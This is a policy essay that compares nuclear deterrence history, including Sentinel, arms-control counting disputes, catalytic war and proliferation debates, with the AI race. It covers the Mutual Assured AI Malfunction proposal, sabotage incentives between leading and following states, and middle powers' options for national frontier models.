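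McNamara had justified those extra warheads as insurance against better Soviet missiles and against Soviet missile defences, which were already under construction around Moscow. The Soviet Union had also begun deploying missiles faster before he announced Sentinel. Each superpower was therefore already responding to the other.

China might still have influenced the Soviet defences. After a conversation with the Soviet ambassador to Washington, an American diplomat in Moscow wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, wondering whether China affected the Soviet attitude to limits on missile defence (National Security Archive, 1967). But the diplomat was puzzled and speculating, so the letter is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

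President Nixon renamed Sentinel "Safeguard" in 1969 and wanted 12 sites, which would defend missile silos and give some protection against China. The Senate approved the first two only after Vice President Agnew broke a tie. By 1970 Congress would pay only for a few sites near missile silos. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, and they reduced this to one in 1974. Congress closed the American site soon after it opened. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole United States until about 1981.

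Burr judges that the treaty prevented a race in missile defences and may have slightly slowed the offensive race. Sentinel may have helped to bring the treaty about. An expert at RAND told Time's *The Missing Card* that a power needed cards to play in negotiations and that the United States had lacked this one. Soviet leaders dismissed the American case for talks in June 1967, but by 1970 they had decided that they didn't want a defensive race. The American programme probably contributed to that decision, though the expense and the poor technology were also reasons.

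### Was China a pretext?

McNamara opposed missile defence but would not break with President Johnson over it, according to Krepon's *Hidden Agendas and Missile Defenses* (2009), which draws on an account by Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time. The Joint Chiefs unanimously wanted a defence, as did their supporters in Congress, and the Soviet Union was building one. An election was also approaching, and Time's *The ABM* repeats a joke that Sentinel, the planned US system, was a defence against American Republicans rather than Chinese Communists.

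Several officials had little fear of China. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, written six weeks before the speech, Rostow (1967) described Chinese military behaviour as extremely cautious and saw "no reason for panic". A later U.S. Department of Defense memorandum called the decision to deploy Sentinel marginal and noted that China had not launched the intercontinental missile that American analysts had predicted for late 1967. The government's main justification for missile defence also changed quickly, from protecting people against China in September 1967 to protecting missiles against a Soviet first strike in March 1969 (*Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s*).

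But some officials took the Chinese threat seriously. In 1970 Ronald Spiers, an assistant secretary of state, wanted a defence that would neutralise Chinese missiles and so support American diplomacy in Asia. Others argued that such a defence would let Washington act against a nuclear-armed China when doing so would otherwise be too risky. They wanted freedom of action in a crisis, which a small force could restrict even if China was unlikely to attack.

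The best explanation is that domestic pressure and the Soviet programme created the demand for a missile defence, while China determined what kind the government could plausibly build. The Joint Chiefs had recommended something close to the $9.9 billion system. By naming China as the enemy, McNamara could approve one that cost about half as much and looked less threatening to Moscow. Without China, he might have avoided building anything, or he might have had to build a system openly aimed at the Soviet Union. If the second is right, China's small arsenal slowed the race a little.

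### Counting other countries' missiles

British and French forces caused a different problem by complicating any agreement on equal limits. Small forces become harder to ignore as the superpowers disarm. An extra 160 missiles belonging to America's allies would give the Western side an advantage of only 7 percent if each superpower were allowed 2,400 missiles and bombers, but would double the Western total if each were allowed 160.

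During the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, the Soviet Union claimed the right to build more missile submarines if Britain and France went beyond the nine they already had or were building. The United States rejected the claim. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev set aside the demand for compensation for British and French forces in 1974, when he and President Ford agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers.

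Britain and France had good reasons to stay out. According to PIR Center (2025), a Russian research group, limits at that stage could have prevented them from building reliable second-strike forces, and Soviet negotiators also wanted them to end their nuclear cooperation with the United States. The group thinks Moscow probably used the issue as leverage.

British and French nuclear forces became a bigger obstacle in the 1981 to 1983 talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which covered missiles that could reach targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, which carried three warheads, and NATO planned to respond with about 570 American missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, about 162, if the United States deployed no new ones. If all the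 Soviet missiles were SS-20s, they would carry 486 warheads.

In a letter to Margaret Thatcher the next August, Andropov (1983) wrote that Moscow had to take British missiles into account but was not asking Britain to accept any obligations. Thatcher, in *Prime Ministerial Private Office files*, replied that British strategic forces "can have no place in any current negotiations at Geneva". President Mitterrand said that the demand was very old and that he would "remain deaf" to it, according to Time's *Concession or Propaganda?*

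A British minister told Parliament that the country's missiles were strategic weapons and belonged in a different negotiation (Hansard, 1983). Denis Healey, a former defence secretary who had objected to Sentinel in 1967, disagreed. He pointed out that Britain's planned Trident force would have as much destructive power as all the SS-20s together, and asked how the government could expect Moscow to ignore it (Hansard, 1982). Healey was right that a warhead does the same damage whichever negotiation covers it. But an American paper in the Reagan Library argued that Moscow's real aim was to stop the American deployment altogether, and Andropov's offer would have done so.

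The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. By February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government had dropped the demand for compensation, though it reserved the right to raise it in later talks. That December the superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Britain and France gave up nothing, and Britain was still preparing to replace Polaris with the more powerful Trident.

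By the time of that treaty, the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, more than enough to deter Britain and France as well as America. British and French missiles gave a reluctant Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse an agreement, and probably delayed one, but the treaty shows that they did not prevent one when Gorbachev wanted it.

### Could a small power start a war between large ones?

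A catalytic war is one in which a third country draws two great powers into fighting each other. Herman Kahn discussed the possibility in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In the crudest version, a small power might anonymously fire a missile from a submarine at an American city, hoping that Washington would blame Moscow. More plausibly, it might start a nuclear war itself and rely on an ally to join in, as Washington feared France would.

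An anonymous attack would be hard to carry out successfully. A superpower with hundreds of missiles has little reason to fire just one, since that would leave its enemy able to retaliate in full. The victim would therefore have reason to suspect an accident or another culprit, and after 1963 it could ask over the Washington–Moscow hotline. A light missile defence might also stop a single missile, which was one of McNamara's arguments for building such a defence.

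No catalytic nuclear war has happened, and there is little evidence of near misses. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to consider a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Castro didn't control the Soviet weapons on the island, and his letter alarmed Khrushchev, who was already looking for a way to end the crisis.

The 1973 war in the Middle East is a better case. Israel appears to have readied some of its nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States soon began flying in conventional arms. In Narang's terms, this was a catalytic posture, meant to bring in the United States. But Elbridge Colby and colleagues, in a 2013 study of the alert, found little sign that it influenced American decisions.

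Later that month, the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert after Brezhnev threatened to send troops to help Egypt. A regional war did bring the superpowers closer to fighting, but Egypt had no nuclear weapons, and the fate of its army mattered more to that crisis than anything Israel did with its missiles. Both superpowers also pressed their allies to accept a ceasefire. Great powers that see they could be dragged into a war have a strong reason to restrain their smaller allies.

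### A duel between three people

A small power might instead do best by keeping out of its rivals' quarrel. Game theorists illustrate this with a three-way duel. A hits with probability 0.3, B hits with probability 0.5, and C always hits. They take turns firing one shot each, in that order, skipping the dead, until one person is left. Each wants only to survive.

Suppose A misses on purpose. B must then fire at C, because otherwise C will kill B next. There are two equally likely results:

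- B hits C. A now has the first shot in a duel with B, and wins with probability 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.462.
- B misses. C kills B, who is the better shot of the two remaining opponents, and A gets one shot at C before C kills A. A survives with probability 0.3.

A's overall chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.462 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.381. The table compares this with what happens if A tries to hit someone.

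| A's first shot | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 0.381 | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| Aims at C | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.245 |
| Aims at B | 0.267 | 0.188 | 0.545 |

A, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, as long as it lets B and C fight first. Hitting C would be a mistake, because B would then have the first shot at A.

A also makes fighting less attractive to B and C. If the two fought alone and B fired first, each would have a 0.5 chance of surviving. If the winner then had to face A, those chances would fall to 0.269 for B and 0.350 for C. A's presence would therefore give them more reason to make peace, if they could, so the example can support the idea that a third power restrains two stronger ones.

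The result depends heavily on the rules. If C fires first, C kills B and then survives with probability 0.7, while A's chance falls to 0.3. If B and C agree to shoot A first, and A deliberately misses, A is certain to die in the first round. Kennedy tentatively sought this kind of agreement when he approached Khrushchev about China's nuclear sites in 1963. If the rules let everyone keep missing on purpose, all three can survive.

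A duellist who has been hit cannot fire back, which is the duel's least realistic rule when applied to nuclear powers. A country with a secure second-strike force can retaliate after an attack, so even the strongest power gains little by striking first. The duel is a better model of the period before such forces exist, when a country's weakness may make attacking it seem less urgent.

### More weapons or fewer?

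In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. He thought that even a small nuclear force makes it obvious how much damage an attacker could suffer, and that new nuclear states would be as careful as the old ones because they too would want to survive. He also argued that a country with enough weapons to retaliate doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal.

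Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a joint book in 1995, thought Waltz expected too much of the organisations that control nuclear weapons. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it can build a secure nuclear force. They may also fail to protect their own weapons from attack, or follow routines that make accidents more likely. Strong civilian control can reduce these problems, but some new nuclear states lack it.

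The record so far cannot settle the argument between Waltz and Sagan. As Waltz would expect, no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, but too few states have had nuclear weapons for too short a time to show that the risk is small. Pakistan's move into Kashmir in 1999, a year after it and India had both tested nuclear weapons, fits Sagan's concern about military organisations, while India's restraint fits Waltz's view. Park argues in *Nuclear Opportunism*, based on the conflicts of 2025, that stability between nuclear arsenals can encourage conventional fighting.

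On the arms race, Sagan's approach explains Sentinel better than Waltz's does. Rostow had argued, much as Waltz later would, that America's retaliatory power was enough to deter China. The government built the defence anyway, largely because its military leaders and their supporters in Congress wanted one. A small nuclear force can therefore lead a superpower to spend more even if the superpower's leaders believe they can already deter that force.

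Forecasters have also worried about nuclear cascades, in which one country's bomb leads its neighbours to build their own. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were probably six in 1970, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and at most seven after India's test in 1974. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them; South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Since Kennedy's warning, about one new nuclear state has appeared each decade.

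Nuclear weapons spread in something like a chain when China's bomb gave India a reason to build one, and India's gave Pakistan a reason. But North Korea's first test in 2006 did not lead South Korea or Japan to build their own bombs, although a United Nations panel had warned two years earlier of a cascade of proliferation. American protection gave both countries an alternative.

The forecasts may have failed partly because governments acted on the warnings, so their failure does not show that there was never any danger. Kennedy had made his forecast conditional on efforts to stop the spread failing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s.

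### China's build-up and the American response

China's nuclear force is no longer small. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos.

American missile defence may be one reason China built new missile silos. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, justified mainly by the threat from North Korea. When it installed the first in 2004, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the whole of the United States. As with Sentinel, a defence against a weak country could threaten a stronger one's ability to retaliate. But China began most of the new silos more than 15 years later, and it may also want protection in a war over Taiwan or the status of a great nuclear power.

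The old dispute over whose weapons to count has also returned. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join nuclear talks with Russia. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs, and Russia answered that Britain and France should join too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

Americans disagree about whether their country needs more warheads. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission concluded that the United States must change the size or make-up of its forces to deter Russia and China at the same time. That June, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined.

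How many more warheads the United States needs in response to China's new silos depends largely on what the warheads are for. If it wants to be able to destroy the silos and assigns two warheads to each, it needs about 600 more. If it only wants to be able to retaliate against Chinese cities and industry, the silos by themselves require no increase, because the missiles in them can't target American submarines at sea. The United States has long aimed at its enemies' nuclear forces, so China's build-up creates pressure for a larger arsenal, but much of that pressure comes from America's choice of targets.

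## Which nuclear reasoning carries over to AI?

A small nuclear force can deter a great power only because of certain facts about nuclear weapons. The table covers six of these facts and whether a small AI developer can rely on anything similar.

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does it hold for a follower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small arsenal does fixed, known damage | A warhead of an old design still destroys a city | A model's threat to a rival depends on the rival's defences, which a better model can improve | Mostly not |
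| A force can survive a first strike | Submarines at sea are hard to find | Copies of a model survive easily, but the data centres that run and improve it may not | For the model, but not for the project |
| Others can see tests and sites | Test explosions shake the ground, and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Satellites can see large data centres, but not what runs inside them | Less than for a leader, because a small project is easier to hide |
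| The victim can identify the attacker | Radar and satellites usually show where a missile came from | Covert sabotage can look like an ordinary fault | Often not, which helps a follower to attack but not to deter attacks |
| Materials are scarce | Few states can make enriched uranium or plutonium | Few companies can make the best chips, but anyone can copy published weights | For training a model, but not for copying one |
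| One more warhead adds little | A state that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from more warheads | Further gains in capability may keep mattering, and one could be decisive | No |

### Why a small stock is not enough

The most important difference from nuclear weapons for a follower in AI is that its threat can shrink without anyone attacking it. Gallois's Denmark could rely on a single submarine because an invader could not weaken Danish warheads by building better ones. But suppose a follower threatens a leader's banks and power stations with 1,000 software flaws that the follower's model has found. If the leader's newer model has already found 950 of them, and engineers have repaired nine in ten of those, the follower can use only 145.

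A follower would also find it hard to prove that its threat is real. A state can test a bomb without helping its enemy survive one, but if a follower demonstrates a software flaw, the victim can repair it. If the follower keeps the flaw secret, the victim may not believe it exists.

Some threats would last longer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang point out that power and water systems can go years or even decades without software patches. An old model might also help someone make a biological weapon, however capable the leaders' models were. But a government could hardly rely on such a weapon as a deterrent, since the disease might spread to its own people.

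It is also unclear how much AI capability would be enough. McNamara could name a level of destruction beyond which more warheads added little, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up military research of every kind, so a leader's next advance could upset any balance a follower had reached.

Nuclear weapons may still give a state that falls behind in AI a small but sufficient deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon doubts that AGI would change this. An attacker would have to destroy every weapon in a single operation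 that it could never rehearse, while the defender could add decoys or hide warheads inside the attacker's own country. If he is right, Britain and France could fall well behind in AI without becoming defenceless, but South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons of its own, would lack this protection.

The argument is weaker for very small forces. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 percent chance of finding each hidden missile launcher or submarine. The attacker would have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding all of them in a force of 100, but an 81 percent chance in a force of four. Britain may have only one missile submarine at sea at a given time.

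In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. They offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science. If something like this happened, the smallest submarine forces would probably lose their protection first.

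### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a kind of deterrence that does not depend on having a large enough stockpile of anything. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the claim that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, in which case the system could harm everyone. A state that saw such a bid coming would therefore sabotage it, and a state that expected sabotage would not make the bid.

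The main target is the AI project, and the attacks could escalate in stages:

- Spying on the developer's staff and communications.
- Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- Physical attacks on the same sites.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that a state could not easily protect its project. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree not to build such protection, much as the ABM Treaty kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles.

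MAIM differs from its nuclear model in when the threat is carried out. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and cannot undo it, so the attacker may doubt that its victim would retaliate. Sabotage could prevent a breakthrough, which makes MAIM mostly deterrence by denial. A state therefore has more reason to carry out its threat, and others should find the threat easier to believe. But the state must also judge from outside, and in time, that a breakthrough is near, whereas a state hit by a nuclear attack knows it has happened.

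The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and "small pariah states", because the threat of sabotage might not restrain them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track the chips, as they do with enriched uranium. Developers would guard their model weights and block dangerous uses. Competitiveness means staying strong in the meantime, for example by adopting AI in the armed forces and making chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

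These two aims conflict somewhat, because if many states took the advice to make their own chips, followers would have more places to buy them and governments would find the chips harder to track.

### Could a follower sabotage a leader?

A government can sabotage a frontier model without having one of its own. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a single unknown flaw in common office or phone software is enough to spy on most AI companies. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, cites a RAND finding that leading developers are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. A follower backed by a good intelligence service could therefore probably damage a leader's training run. Its AI researchers might help by recognising which projects were dangerous. A start-up with fifty employees could do much less, and any sabotage it attempted would be a crime.

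Stopping a leader for long would be harder. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. A loss of 10,000 chips would equal everything South Korea plans to buy for its national project, but only about 0.2 percent of the American total. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, notes that the size and diversity of the American industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Vulnerability under MAIM is therefore much less mutual between a leader and a small developer than between two leaders.

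Whether a follower would want to attack depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. In a rough model, sabotage is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that it stops the leader, *G* is what the follower would lose if the leader succeeded, and *C* is the expected cost of retaliation. Pruet and colleagues compare two possibilities. If AI improves gradually, *G* is small and the follower does better to wait. If the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, *G* may be large enough to justify an attack. With *p* at 50 percent and *C* at 20, the follower should wait if *G* is 10 but attack if it is 100. Between these cases lies what they call "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary elsewhere. The follower's decision would then depend largely on whether it could defend itself in those areas.

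A short lag can make waiting safer. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to turn a new capability into a weapon, while a follower that reaches the same capability needs 12 months to turn it into a defence. If the follower is eight months behind, its defence is ready four months before the weapon. If it is 14 months behind, its defence is ready two months after the weapon, so it has a stronger motive for sabotage.

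The follower may also benefit from the leader's progress. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of it afterwards. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and Chinese spies would do better to steal the research. A small developer that relies on distillation has a similar reason not to sabotage the developer whose models it distils.

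The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a follower whose AI project is worth much less than the leader's. A state that is losing the race might gladly see both projects destroyed. Mueller therefore thinks a leader would probably have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry, but such threats are harder to believe when the sabotage is small.

### Would a leader sabotage a follower?

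By MAIM's reasoning, a follower that is clearly behind should be fairly safe, because it is not about to dominate anyone. It becomes a target if it seems likely to overtake the leaders, or if they fear that it will lose control of a dangerous system. A reckless developer could cause that fear even from well behind the frontier. The leaders might also class a hostile small state as a rogue actor and cut off its chips.

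In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. Followers have reason to worry about both motives. Mueller cites this work for the possibility that a state that already had AGI would attack its competitors to preserve its lead. The nearest follower would be an obvious target of such an attack.

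Governments' beliefs about AI matter here as much as its capabilities. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the same RAND study, says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Officials who know nothing about AGI are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to prepare for it. Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. A follower should probably be careful too, because a national project that promises world-leading AI to win funding could alarm a rival it is years away from being able to threaten.

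The follower might not notice an attack. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so a disappointing model is weak evidence of sabotage. If the follower cannot tell whether it was attacked, or by whom, it cannot deter the next attack by threatening retaliation. It can still rely on denial by protecting its systems, keeping spare copies and arranging to use computing power in allied countries.

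### Does one more saboteur help?

Suppose several states can each sabotage a bid for dominance, and they act independently. Suppose also that each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the figure used in the table.

| States able to sabotage | Chance of stopping a real bid, if each has a 40% chance | Same, if each has an 80% chance | Chance that at least one attacks a harmless project |
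|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 99% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | Nearly 100% | 23% |

If the two existing states are unreliable at sabotage, adding a third raises the chance of stopping a real bid by 14 percentage points and the risk of a mistaken attack by about 5. If they are already good at it, a third state raises the chance of stopping a real bid by only 3 points, while the risk of a mistaken attack still rises by about 5. Beaufre's argument for several centres of decision is likewise weaker when the existing centres are already effective.

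An extra saboteur also makes it harder to know whom to blame. If a follower secretly spoiled an American training run, Washington might retaliate against China. A catalytic war, in which a third party sets two powers against each other, was far-fetched with nuclear weapons. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, each leader expects covert sabotage from the other, so a follower's attack would look like the one the victim expected from its rival. If two leaders can already restrain each other, another state capable of sabotage is therefore more likely to destabilise the arrangement than to stabilise it.

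### Could states tell when to act?

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that the most dangerous time may be a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't judge one another's progress. She thinks faster development could be safer if rivals could observe it. Brundage expects haste to cause accidents and conflict, partly because it tempts developers to neglect safety. He also says that knowing where the chips are is not enough to judge a rival's progress, because one country may secretly control a data centre in another, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and a developer with better algorithms can do more with them. Pruet and colleagues say AI might make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside.

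Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can learn a lot by spying and can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day check a developer's code and report only whether it had followed the rules, without revealing its secrets.

These measures would probably work better on leaders than on followers. Suppose a leading country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 950,000. The missing 50,000 would be only 5% of that country's chips, but five times the number South Korea plans to buy. An inspection accurate enough to rule out a secret bid by a leader could therefore miss a small developer's entire project. Being hard to detect could protect the developer from sabotage, but it could also lead a nervous rival to assume the project is more dangerous than it is.

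Even with good information, states would still have to decide which projects to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement, and they want states to leave ordinary consumer services alone, but many projects fall between the two. They propose more transparency and an escalation ladder that every state understands. However, a state could know exactly how its rivals would respond without knowing what would provoke them, and the paper lists defining thresholds among the problems with no clean solution.

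Mueller points out that a precise threshold has drawbacks too, because a rival can safely go right up to it. Brundage would tie threats of force to published safety standards, so that a state would at least know which rule it had broken. The choice of rule matters a lot to followers. A follower would reach a capability limit some months after the leader, but a ban on bids for dominance might never apply to it if it stayed behind.

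### What if computing spreads out, or sabotage escalates?

Sabotage is easiest when a project needs a few enormous data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that most AI computing is still in large data centres, and suggests that AI inspections could help if development later needs fewer resources or less centralisation. Inspections would help more with finding dangerous projects than with stopping them. If the computing needed for a given capability falls ninefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 next year and 1,200 the year after. Attacking the largest data centres could delay the first dangerous system, but would do less to stop followers from building one later.

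Sabotage might also start a war between nuclear powers. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using covert cyberattacks rather than physical ones, building data centres far from cities, and possibly installing switches that let rivals jointly turn off dangerous projects. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, because states that want the benefits of better AI have a reason to accept inspections. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other over AI.

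*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. It recommends that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, because a country that can withstand sabotage has less reason to fear it. A leader can spend much more on resilience than a small developer, so if all of them tried to become more resilient, the small developers could be left as the easiest targets.

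### A stalemate or a sprint?

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first to build AGI would gain so large an advantage that the logic of mutual destruction no longer applies. Each side would launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. The article calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which both Washington and Beijing know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more.

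Suppose victory counts as a loss of 0, defeat as 0.5 and a catastrophe as 1. Suppose also that the rival is about to launch a system with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting leads to catastrophe half the time and defeat the other half, for an expected loss of 0.75. Launching an equally dangerous system first has an expected loss of 0.5. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so it is no reason to wait.

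The state could also choose sabotage. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of preventing the launch, and preventing it causes no loss, the expected loss is 0.3, before counting any retaliation. The Lowy Institute article therefore dismisses deterrence too quickly, although the calculation also shows why an attack might be tempting. A follower many months behind cannot launch first. If it believes the winner will take everything, it can only wait, attack or try to negotiate. A large first-mover advantage is therefore particularly bad for crisis stability when a hostile state is behind.

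Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection doubt that winning the race would bring such a large advantage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and think that uncertainty about any lead would discourage drastic action. Fearon thinks that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power. The short lags between today's released models fit Vaynman and Volpe's view, but a few months' lead might not remain harmless if AI began to improve much faster.

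Leaders that recognise a shared danger may also cooperate, which followers may not welcome. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control to a series of game models, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. Such a cartel might reduce rivalry among its members while making it harder for anyone else to catch up. Kennedy similarly hoped to work with Khrushchev against China's nuclear weapons programme.

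### What followers can learn from nuclear history

A small amount of AI capability cannot deter as a small nuclear arsenal can, but other nuclear lessons do apply to AI. One is that a newcomer is in danger from the time it alarms a rival until it can withstand an attack. Missile submarines ended this period for Britain and France. An AI developer has no equivalent, because even if it hides copies of its model, it still needs large data centres to improve it. The danger could last for as long as a hostile rival thinks the developer might catch up.

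A weak country can also lead a strong one to arm in ways that alarm a third, as China did with Sentinel. Suppose the United States fortified its data centres against attacks by a small hostile state. The fortifications would also make Chinese sabotage less likely to succeed, so by MAIM's reasoning Beijing might conclude that Washington was preparing a bid for dominance. A large cyber force for use against rogue developers could cause similar alarm.

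Small developers could also complicate negotiations between the leaders, as British and French missiles did. Suppose the United States and China agreed to equal limits on computing power, and an American ally had a tenth as much as each, adding 10 percent to the American side. If both leaders then cut theirs to a fifth and the ally cut nothing, it would add 50 percent. China could reasonably object, and could also use the ally as an excuse if it did not want an agreement. But allies might also make the United States seem less threatening. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project without China could still reassure Beijing if America's partners seemed likely to restrain it.

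## What does a middle power gain or risk by building its own frontier AI?

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

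A middle power is a state with substantial economic and technical strength, other than the United States or China. The cut-off gave these states an obvious reason to want their own frontier AI. Building a model could protect them against another cut-off, but it is expensive, and the model may attract attackers and thieves.

### What middle powers can build now

Japan and South Korea are paying for national models, while the European Union is mostly paying for data centres. Most of the figures below come from Brookings.

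| Project | Scale | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | First major model around fiscal year 2028, a robotics model around 2030 |
| South Korea's national project | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | From March 2027, if parliament approves |
| Up to seven EU "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) | Up to €10 billion of public money and, the EU hopes, at least €20 billion of private money | First ones open around mid-2028 |
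| Five American companies, for comparison | Over $700 billion of capital spending, much of it on AI | 2026 alone |

The Japanese and Korean projects would have 37,500 chips between them. That is less than 1 percent of the five million or more AI chips that Pruet and colleagues estimate the United States has, though the Asian chips would be newer than most of the American ones. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes gigafactories with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. If all seven opened with that many, Europe would gain 700,000 chips, about a seventh of the present American total, which will have grown by then.

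South Korea has done well with limited resources. Its science ministry reports that the country produced eight of the models Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. However, this count measures how active a country's developers are, not how close they are to the frontier.

The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, still trains models but has expanded into hosting other developers' models and selling European computing capacity. Brookings points to its growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. Noetra and the Korean project also need Nvidia's chips, so the US government could hold back all three by restricting chip exports.

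### Insurance against being cut off

A government that lost access to American models could still download open-weight models, which are about four to seven months behind the frontier. A national model is useful as insurance only if it is better than those. If the best open model were six months behind, a national model nine months behind would add no protection, while one four months behind would give the country a model two months ahead of the best it could download.

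In the Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing*, Guy Ward-Jackson similarly calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" because they would fall behind the leading models within months. He thinks open models let countries use AI without becoming dependent.

A country can rely on open models only while somebody keeps publishing good ones. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, calls open models' continued catching up an equaliser "for now". Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a government may not trust them with its power grid or army. If the best open model it trusted were fifteen months behind the frontier, a national model nine months behind would give it the same capabilities six months sooner.

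A country also needs computers to run whatever model it has. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, making it easy to move work between cloud providers, and maintaining open models as a fallback. This would cost far less than training at the frontier. Even if a national project never catches up, it might still be worth having because it leaves the country with engineers who know how to train and adapt a model.

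Insurance of this kind should have little effect on the contest between the United States and China. It takes some customers from the leaders but doesn't bring anyone closer to overtaking them.

### Pooling resources in a club

ECFR thinks catching up is probably too expensive for any one middle power, so it wants the EU to start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would do joint research and share computing power. For example, Europe might let a Japanese company train a model in one of its gigafactories in return for money and access to Japanese facilities. ECFR also wants the club to pursue less explored approaches, such as AI for robots, in case today's methods reach their limits. It concedes that a cheaper approach would still need a lot of computing power.

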